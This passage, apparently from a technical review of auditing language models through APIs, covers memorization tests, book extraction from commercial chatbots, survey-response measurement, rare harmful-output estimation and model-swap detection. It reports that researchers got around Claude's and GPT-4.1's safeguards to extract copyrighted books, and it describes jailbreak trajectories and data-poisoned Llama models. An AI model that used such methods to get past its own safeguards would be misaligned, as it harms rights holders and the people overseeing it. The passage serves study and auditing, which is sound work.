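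This last reduction occurs because the calculation assumes that an attacker with a shorter list of probabilities can choose ideal settings for fewer tokens. The remaining tokens therefore keep their ordinary probabilities instead of 1/r. Shortening the list doesn't change the text the model generates or how much it has memorized.

### Comparing training text with text the model never saw

A high generation probability isn't enough to show memorization, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately absurd test, in which OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, was asked to repeat passages included in the prompt. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training data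 ended, so its repetition of the training passages isn't evidence that it memorized them.

They therefore propose comparing every suspected training passage, or candidate, with similar passages that the model can't have seen. These controls should match the candidates in type of source, format and length, and the auditor must score them in exactly the same way. Anything that makes text easier to produce without memorization, such as copying from the prompt, then raises the scores of both groups.

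The comparison becomes a formal test, called a conformal test, when the auditor counts how many of the N controls score at least as high as the candidate:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the auditor claims memorization only when p is 0.01 or less, a passage the model never saw has at most a 1% chance of being a false positive. This guarantee assumes that the unseen passage comes from the same population as the controls. A threshold below 0.001 requires more controls, because 999 can't produce a p that small.

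The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect up to about 50 false alarms. A high p does not rule out memorization, since a different prompt might give a different result.

The test is valid for any score, provided that the auditor treats candidates and controls alike. An auditor with only a top-20 list could therefore assign a floor probability to any token missing from the list. This would estimate a passage's probability poorly, but it would distort the controls in the same way, so the false-positive guarantee would still hold. The auditor would probably detect fewer memorized passages, because the list hides differences between unlikely tokens.

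### How long a match has to be

Cooper and colleagues applied their method to Wikipedia with the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by greedy decoding.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive level set by the controls |
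|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive level is 24% of the apparent extraction rate, so one would expect about a quarter of the matches from predictable text alone, though the comparison can't identify which ones. For 50-token continuations, the false-positive level is based on only one matching control passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

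Longer passages provide better evidence of memorization, even when the model rarely generates them. Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis with exact probabilities under top-k sampling with k = 40, and set the false-positive level at about 0.1%. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because many controls also scored highly, while a 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089. After subtracting false positives, they found memorization in 2.64% of the longer continuations and 1.06% of the shorter ones.

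Without scoring access, an auditor would need about 340,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a continuation with that probability even once.

### Memorized but not extractable

The gap between scoring and sampling is far larger for books. Cooper and colleagues tested four books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book by the same author published after the training data cutoff. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for instance, was *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They moved through each book in overlapping windows, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability of the next 50.

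The highest-scoring window in the control book set the threshold for memorization. The researchers first had to remove quotations from older works, which the model could have memorized. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Probabilities this small can be evidence of memorization because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage reaches 10⁻²⁷ if its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.29. That probability is unremarkable for a single token, but no 50-token stretch of new prose in that control book averaged that high.

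| Book | Share above its threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no memorization, with only one window above its threshold. This result is reassuring because a faulty method might have found memorization in every book.

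These thresholds lack the conformal test's error guarantee because each is the highest score in a single control book, and overlapping windows aren't independent draws. A different control book could have given a different threshold. But the last column of the table shows that raising the threshold 100,000-fold would leave most of the result intact.

In practice, an auditor could not find most of these passages by sampling. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, the auditor would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of generating it. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ would take a million times longer.

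Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that meet two conditions: the passage scores above the threshold set by matched text, and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries and a 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if a match may differ by up to five tokens. When matches must be exact, more than half of the book counts as memorized under the first condition but fails the second.

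A court deciding whether the weights contain a copy of the book may care about the 68.5% figure, while a publisher worried about readers getting the text from a chatbot may care about the 12.3% figure. An auditor who can only sample text cannot measure the 68.5% figure and can estimate the 12.3% figure only at great expense.

Auditors can also extract text with beam search instead of sampling. Beam search keeps several possible continuations and extends the most likely ones. An earlier study used it to reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. Commercial APIs generally don't offer beam search, so a passage can be extractable from downloaded weights but not through an API.

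### What membership scores require

Membership inference usually starts from how well the model predicts a text. The simplest score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logprob, and lower values suggest membership. The earlier passage, with a probability of 0.95 at every token, has a perplexity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. To calculate perplexity, the auditor needs the probability of every token in a text the auditor supplies.

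Min-K% averages the logprobs of the least likely K% of tokens in a text, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains more very unlikely tokens. (This K is a percentage, unrelated to the K of a top-K list.) A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. If K is 20 and the two least likely of ten tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is the average of −4.61 and −3.22, or −3.91.

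Min-K% therefore also needs scoring access. A top-K list is a poor replacement because the score depends on the least likely tokens, which are most often missing from the list.

Min-K%++ needs still more. It compares each token's logprob with what would be typical at that position:

score = (logprob of the token − μ) / σ

Here μ is the probability-weighted average logprob over the whole vocabulary, and σ is the standard deviation. The auditor then averages the lowest K% of these scores. Since μ is the negative entropy, a truncated list distorts it in the same way as it distorts entropy.

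In the earlier example distribution, five listed tokens share 0.85 of the probability and 1,000 hidden ones share the rest. Suppose the text's actual token is the second on the list, with a probability of 0.20. With the full distribution, μ is −2.43 and σ is 2.79, so the token scores 0.29, which means it is more predictable than average for its position. After renormalizing the five listed tokens, μ becomes −1.14 and σ becomes 0.85, so the score falls to −0.36 and the token appears less predictable than average.

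Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* that Min-K%++ can use either the full distribution or the corresponding mean and standard deviation. A provider could therefore support this test by returning three numbers per position (the supplied token's logprob, the mean and the standard deviation) instead of more than 100,000.

Niu and colleagues combine several such scores for each chunk of a document, then merge the chunk scores into one document score. They compare it with the scores of documents known to be outside the training data, much as the conformal test does. When they check many documents, they use a standard statistical correction to limit the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data.

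The comparison still depends on the controls. In one test, Niu and colleagues label 105 classic books published by 2021 as members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members. A score could separate these groups simply because older or more famous books are easier to predict. Their test on scientific papers is more convincing because the non-members come from the same collection as the members, from a part that the model's developers set aside before training.

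Other methods compare models instead of texts. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that most memorization scores compare the probability a model gives a text with the probability from some reference, so the choice of reference determines what counts as memorization. Using a general language model as the reference removes the effect of ordinary grammar, but still counts knowledge of a specialized subject as memorization. They instead split the data in half at random and train one model on each half, so that whatever can be learned from both halves cancels out. Developers can do this, but outside auditors usually can't retrain the model, so they rely on control texts.

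### Looking for books in commercial models

Leading commercial models no longer return probabilities for text an auditor supplies, so most research on memorization in them has to rely on the text they generate. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words in the right order. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

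| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest match | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results don't rank the models by risk. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. This book was an extreme case, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

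Still, positive results like these are convincing without probabilities, because a model doesn't reproduce thousands of words of a novel by coincidence. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the first step.

Much shorter matches are harder to interpret. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three commercial or open models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other books. The researchers prompted each model with detailed summaries of a book's passages and generated 100 outputs per summary. They counted a word of the book as reproduced if it fell within a match of at least five words.

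Cooper, a co-author of the studies by Hayes's and Ahmed's teams, argues that five words are far too few and that the summaries could supply many of the matching words. The researchers removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a model given the names, events and order of a scene could still produce some of the author's phrases without having memorized them.

One of the study's own experiments supports this criticism. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after further training on synthetic stories, but its longest exact match stayed at 18 words. The study did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises by chance.

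The study's long matches are much stronger evidence. For *Gone Girl*, the further-trained GPT model produced 44 matches longer than 20 words, while the baseline produced none. The longest match for any book was about 460 words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. Further training on other books therefore seems to bring out memorized text, but the coverage percentages don't measure how much.

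### When an auditor finds nothing

Failure to extract text from a commercial model is much weaker evidence than success, because several things other than the model's memory can prevent a match. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues note that this doesn't show the model hadn't memorized the rest. The model also sometimes complied with a request it had previously refused.

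Output filters can hide memorization completely. In early tests, Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about its protection against reciting copyrighted text. An auditor's software might record this as a failed match, although the filter may have blocked the response because it matched copyrighted text. Auditors should count empty and blocked responses separately from responses that contain different text.

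The loss of prefilled answers also makes discoverable extraction harder. This method relies on the model continuing a passage as if completing a document, but chat models tend to reply to the passage instead. Without prefilling, the auditor has to ask for a continuation, which the model may refuse to give.

Refusals and output filters can make a passage harder to extract without changing how well the model has memorized it. Suppose the model refuses to continue the 50-token passage from the earlier example in 95% of runs, and the passage still has a probability of 0.077 in the other 5%. The chance of a match falls to 0.0038 per try, and a 95% chance of at least one match takes nearly 780 tries instead of 38. If a filter also blocks every long match, no number of tries is enough.

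Control texts can't fully solve this problem. A filter that recognizes famous books will block matches from them but let through text from an unknown new book, so comparing the two will understate memorization. An auditor can check whether the method works by trying a well-known public-domain book such as *Frankenstein*, nearly all of which Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If extraction fails there too, the auditor has learned almost nothing about the other books. If it succeeds, a filter may still be blocking the copyrighted ones, and ruling that out requires scoring access or an unfiltered version of the endpoint.

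## Measuring behavior under limited outputs and fixed decoding settings

An auditor testing for memorization knows the exact words to look for. Refusals, opinions and harmful advice can take many forms, so an auditor measuring them has to decide which outputs count. One approach is to ask a question with a fixed set of answers and read the probabilities of the first token, though a truncated list of probabilities can distort the result. Another is to generate many replies and have a judge, usually a second model, classify them, but the counts can be distorted by the decoding settings.

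### Reading opinions from the first token

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* uses OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, the paper takes the model's probability for each option letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. In 2023, OpenAI's API returned at most 100 logprobs per position and AI21's returned at most 10, so some option letters could be missing. The paper gives a missing option the highest probability it could have, as described earlier.

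That value can't exceed 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of tokens in the list, so the maximum is about 1% for a list of 100 tokens and 9% for a list of 10. An apparent difference in opinion between an OpenAI model and an AI21 model could therefore come partly from the different list lengths of the two APIs.

Rescaling magnifies the error when the model rarely starts its reply with a letter. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "I", which usually begins a refusal, 0.02 to A and 0.01 to B. C is missing from a list whose last entry has a probability of 0.005. C then receives 0.005, which rescaling turns into 14%, even if its real probability is close to zero. The rescaled figures also don't show that the model usually declines to answer.

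### When the written answer differs

Reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities made sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that early language models followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the options by probability instead. But models trained as assistants often start with "Sure" or explain why they won't answer, so the first token may not correspond to any of the options.

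*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely option letter with the answer that six such models wrote under greedy decoding. On 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all. Mismatches also lowered the measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

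| Model | Mismatches on MMLU | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

If a greedy reply starts with an option letter, that letter must also be the most likely option, so most mismatches probably come from replies that start some other way. An auditor with a top-K list can check for this by adding up the probabilities of the option letters. If the total is low, the first-token probabilities are a poor guide to the eventual answer.

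The prompt can also distort the probabilities, even when their total is high. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question with the answer "C", its first-token probabilities favored C on about 85% of the real questions. Without the sample, and with an instruction to start with a single letter, they favored C on 32%. The model's written answers were spread more evenly, so most of the apparent preference for C came from the sample.

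Other researchers have found that repeated answers closely match the model's probabilities. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) put each OpinionQA question to OLMo 7B 100 times and compared the answers with the model's logprobs. The average Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to make two distributions match, was only 0.034, but this was a favorable case because OLMo was the best-performing model on these questions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* likewise found that first-token probabilities closely tracked repeated answers to questions from the World Values Survey.

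These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who found mismatch rates from 9% to 66% depending on the model and questions. First-token readings can work well for a model that answers immediately in the requested format. The auditor has to check this for each model and prompt, for example by sampling 100 replies to a small subset of the questions.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to obtain survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. The researchers changed the order and labels of the options and measured how consistently each method gave the same answer, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). For the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Forcing the model to write a valid option in a fixed format scored 0.74, and letting it answer freely and then classify its own reply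 scored 0.76.

Forcing the model to answer was reasonable because the aim was to predict how particular people would answer. An auditor can't use that method to find out whether a model will discuss abortion, for instance, because it makes refusal impossible.

### A yes/no question in place of scoring

Auditors can also reduce a more complicated behavior to a question about the first token. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email program. They tested whether information from an unauthorized source, such as an outside note naming the wrong recipient, influenced which action an agent chose. Their main measure requires scoring access, because it uses the probability of every token in a specified action.

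GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned only top-K lists of token probabilities for generated text. The researchers asked each model whether the context supported a proposed action and calculated log P(yes) − log P(no) from the first token of its answer. They removed the unauthorized information and measured how much the score changed. They compared this change between cases where the full audit of open models had found a lot of unauthorized influence and cases where it had found little.

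The average shift for GPT-4o mini was 3.69 in high-influence cases and 2.98 in low-influence cases. For GPT-4o the shifts were 1.41 and 1.45, so the yes/no proxy didn't separate the two groups. The proxy may have failed, or GPT-4o may be sensitive to different cases from the open models. On two open models that allowed both methods, results from yes/no questions correlated with those from direct scoring at 0.73 and 0.76. The proxy therefore preserves much of the pattern, but it measures the model's judgment of an action, not its tendency to take it.

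The researchers dropped five of the 360 GPT-4o mini results because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list. Such exclusions can remove the most extreme scores, since "no" is most likely to be missing when the model gives "yes" a probability close to 1. The list still limits how probable the missing word can be. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99 and "no" can't exceed 0.0001, the score is at least 9.2.

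### Two truncation tests with opposite results

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) introduces a measure of how a model moves between refusal and compliance as it replies to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. It uses about 50 refusal tokens, from words such as "Sorry" and "illegal", and about 50 compliance tokens, from phrases such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At each position, the measure is the average of the ten highest compliance logits minus the average of the ten highest refusal logits. Across 720 attacks on four models, the point at which the refusal average first exceeded the compliance average predicted whether the attack succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.78.

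They then recalculated the measure for Llama 3.1 8B with only the top K tokens. The ranges cover three types of attack.

| Tokens kept | Refusal tokens still present | Correlation with the full measure | Positions with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7–1.5% | −0.20 to 0.12 | 47–64% |
| 20 | 2.0–3.2% | −0.12 to −0.01 | 52–58% |
| 200 | 6.5–10.9% | 0.04 to 0.47 | 59–67% |

On average, a top-20 list contained only one or two of the 51 refusal tokens. The truncated measure was barely better than chance at showing whether refusal or compliance was more likely, and it was still unreliable when the list was extended to 200 tokens.

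*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports a very different result from a search for poisoned tasks. An attacker poisons a task by adding training examples that make the model insert chosen content whenever it performs that task. One poisoned model, for instance, mentioned Guatemala in most of the verses it wrote. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content, but can query the model from both before and after the extra training.

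The method takes up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks. The original model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and both models assign next-token probabilities at each position in that text. The method ranks the tasks by how much the two sets of probabilities differ and passes the top three to a second stage, which looks for repeated content in generated replies. The researchers tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

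| Probabilities used | Poisoned task in the top three | Task correctly reported after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 73 | 55 |
| Top 20 and the remaining total | 74 | 55 |
| Top 5 and the remaining total | 76 | 55 |
| Top 20, renormalized | 71 | 54 |
| Top 5, renormalized | 65 | 49 |

Differences of one to three models are too small to show that truncation helps, but truncation did little harm as long as the researchers kept the total probability of the missing tokens.

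The two measures respond differently because they give unlikely tokens different weights. Park and colleagues average logits, so a token can affect the result however unlikely it is. If one of the ten refusal tokens fell from a probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, with the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged, its logit would fall by 9.2 and the average by 0.92. That is a large change for a measure that averaged only −1.4 in one set of attacks. A top-K list sets an upper limit on a missing token's logprob but no lower limit, so the error in the average has no limit either.

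Sun and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which weights each token by its probability. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

When the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models is measured in bits, a group of tokens can contribute no more than the average of the total probabilities the models give it. Suppose one model gives "the" 0.68 and "a" 0.30, the other gives them 0.30 and 0.68, and both leave 0.02 for other tokens. The two listed tokens contribute 0.109 bits. The hidden tokens can add at most 0.02 bits, however many there are and however the models divide the remaining probability among them.

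Renormalization hurts this method because training can move probability between the listed and unlisted tokens, and renormalization hides that shift. If the top five tokens hold 0.95 of the probability in one model and 0.70 in the other, in the same relative proportions, renormalization makes the two lists identical. Keeping the remaining probability as a single outcome gives a difference of 0.085 bits.

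The search for poisoned tasks also tolerates more error because it averages over many positions and needs only a ranking. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated next-token probabilities without any returned probabilities, using up to 16 samples after each piece of text. The ranking of these estimates was highly correlated with the ranking of the real values.

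Sun and colleagues' method works with lists of only five tokens per position, but many APIs still can't support it. The auditor needs these lists for a text they supply, and OpenAI returns them only for text the model generates. The auditor also needs access to the model from before the extra training.

### What a clean test shows

Sun and colleagues' second stage needs only 90 replies per task, because it looks for content that appears in at least 60% of them. Rare behavior takes far more. As with repeated extraction attempts, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p, the probability of a harmful reply:

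p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor samples n replies and finds none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand harmless replies therefore put the limit at about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one reply is harmful, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 470,000 samples to support the same claim. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful replies, the limit for a test that finds none rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

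The samples must also represent the population the claim is about. An auditor who draws 300 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has 300,000 replies but only 1,000 independent prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always produced a harmful reply and the others never did, there would be a 37% chance that a random set of 1,000 prompts included no harmful ones. The auditor might then report a rate below 1 in 100,000 when the true average was 1 in 1,000.

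The result also holds only for the decoding settings that produced the samples. Suppose a model's reply to a dangerous request begins with "I" with probability 0.97, that two other openings have probabilities of 0.012 and 0.009, and that all three lead to refusals. "Sure" has a probability of 0.004 and always leads to harmful instructions. Other harmless openings share the remaining 0.005.

| Settings | How often "Sure" appears | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
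|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cut | Once in 250 | 750 |
| T = 0.5, no cut | Once in 59,000 | 176,000 |
| T = 1, top-p of 0.99 | Never | No number is enough |

Even a mild top-p cut removes "Sure", because the three refusals hold 0.991 of the probability. An auditor could collect 300,000 refusals from this endpoint and correctly conclude that it almost never complies, but without the cut the same model would comply once in 250 attempts.

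In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found many such hidden replies in real models. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them, and compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with any harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
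|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison between models also depended on the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but with 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

The right-hand column, however, is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly labeled one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of safe requests would appear to have at least one harmful reply. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies. Still, an auditor making this kind of claim should have people read the flagged replies.

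### Estimating rare behavior with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by making harmful replies more common and then correcting for the change. They alter the model's internal activations so that it is less likely to refuse, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by how likely it was under the original:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ [P_original(x) / P_altered(x)] × h(x)

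Here x is a reply, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

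They also used it to test 25 rewordings of almost every request. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million. One rewording raised it to 19%. So an accurate estimate for one wording can be a poor measure of the risk from people who word the same request differently.

An outside auditor of a commercial model can't use this method, because altering the activations requires the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model instead. They pause many replies partway through, copy those that seem to be heading toward the rare behavior, and drop some of the others. Each copy gets a share of the original's sampling weight, so the estimate is correct on average. The best version uses the model's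 internal states early on to decide which replies to copy. A simpler version scores only the text written so far.

The methods were tested on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 samples. Each method was run 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The last row and last column of the table are derived from the published figures.

| Method | Error of the average over 40 runs | Standard deviation of one run, as a multiple of the true rate |
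|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble with internal states (smallest error) | 1.0% | 1.7 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 34.7% | 3.0 |
| Weighted ensemble with text scores only | 49.7% | 3.9 |
| Direct sampling | — | 2.4 |

The 1.0% error is for an average over 40 runs, and a single run could easily be wrong by more than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain by about 28%, because it came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The standard deviations therefore give a fairer comparison. The version with internal states was as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples, while the version that an outsider might be able to run was less precise than direct sampling.

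Liu, Didier and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 8B gave three kinds of harmful reply, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, using 1,024 samples per run. The errors were 14–26% with internal states, 32–61% with text scores and 31–129% with importance sampling. For the two more common kinds, direct sampling would have varied between runs about as much as the best method, or slightly less. The best method had a clear advantage only at 0.25%, where its spread was less than half that of direct sampling.

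Weighted ensembles also have an advantage when an auditor changes the definition of harm. The researchers lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the versions with internal states had errors of 1–2%, while importance sampling's error rose to 58% because its samples were concentrated on stories that met the original definition.

Some researchers estimate how often random prompts lead to a particular output, which differs from the rate of harmful replies to one prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two, but its method samples in the space of the model's internal activations, which outside auditors cannot access.

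Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful output from any prompt in a much larger set. They measure this probability for each prompt in the small set and fit a curve to the ten highest values. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. If the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent of 10 shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and does so again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000.

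In a test on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts can warn of a problem, but a low one is weak evidence of safety.

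Most of these experiments also relied on logprobs. The researchers measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword such as "bleach" after the words leading up to it. The keyword test also requires prefilling the answer. An auditor with only sampled text would have to estimate the probability for each prompt by repeated sampling, which takes many samples when nearly all the probabilities are tiny.

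### How temperature and top-p change measured rates

Temperature has the largest proportional effect on rare behavior, but it can change common behavior too. If a reply depends on one choice between two tokens, and the behavior has probability q at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

| Rate at T = 1 | Rate at T = 0.5 | Rate under greedy decoding |
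|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

Lower temperatures make minority behavior rarer. If a model describes one group negatively 45% of the time and another 55% of the time, the gap is 10 points at temperature 1, 20 points at temperature 0.5 and 100 points under greedy decoding. But if the rates are 10% and 30%, the gap disappears under greedy decoding because both rates drop to zero.

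*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) similarly found that greedy decoding with GPT-2 produced disproportionately high ratios between the scores for women and men, although this test used only one reply per prompt. The length of the generated text also changed the ratio, but not in a consistent direction.

More recent studies differ on how much the settings matter. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models agreed with biased statements about Nepali society. Average agreement rose from 0.364 at a top-p of 0.3 to 0.414 at a top-p of 0.85 or more, while bias in the models' own completions hardly changed. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a test of bias in video game characters, raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0 to 1 changed the most sensitive score by only about 5%.

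The direction of the effect also varies. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no temperature that minimized bias in every model, although one model became steadily less biased as the temperature fell. *DIF* (2025), a test of implicit bias, found that changing the temperature added a lot of noise but produced no clear pattern.

The two-token calculation may explain part of this disagreement. Lowering the temperature should make a bias less frequent on prompts where it appears in a minority of replies and more frequent on prompts where it appears in most. An average over both kinds of prompt could rise, fall or stay the same. Auditors would learn more from the rate for each prompt, but few studies sample enough replies to estimate it.

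A single reply doesn't reliably show whether a model will refuse a prompt, even at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds and found that 5–12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. Tiny numerical differences in hardware calculations probably caused some switches, and inconsistent judging caused others, including at least nine of the 81 for Qwen 2.5. At temperature 1, 12–24% of prompts switched. If a model refused a prompt last month and answers it today, the change is therefore weak evidence that its safety training has changed.

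### Whether the provider's settings are enough

A provider can reasonably reply that an audit should use the same settings its customers get. Such an audit may be enough for a buyer like the school mentioned earlier, but it supports claims only about one product on one date. The provider might later remove a top-p cut to make its output more varied, and unless it announced the change, the old audit would still appear to apply. The model itself can also change without notice, and detecting that requires separate checks.

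The same model may run in a chat app, in an API and on another company's cloud service, each with its own settings. A clean result from one may not apply to the others. If the provider doesn't disclose the settings, an auditor who finds no harmful replies can't tell whether the model rarely produces them or the settings block them.

Even with identical settings, users collectively see rare behavior that an auditor is likely to miss. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Liu, Didier and colleagues. At that volume, a behavior that occurred in one reply in 100,000 would appear 25,000 times a day, but an auditor who sampled 1,000 replies would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

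An auditor who finds no instances of a behavior should therefore report the product, the date, the prompts, the known settings and the upper limit on the behavior's rate. For example, the auditor could write that the API, on its default settings, gave no harmful replies to 3,000 randomly chosen customer prompts on 1 December, so the rate for that product on that day was below 0.1%.

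## Checking which model an endpoint is serving

An audit result may no longer hold if the provider starts serving a different model under the same name. Auditors can look for such changes from outside, but how small a change they can detect depends heavily on whether the endpoint returns probabilities.

### How a served model can differ from the named one

Updates are the simplest cause. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts open models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A program that kept sending the old name would have received the new model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found the switch in the company's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

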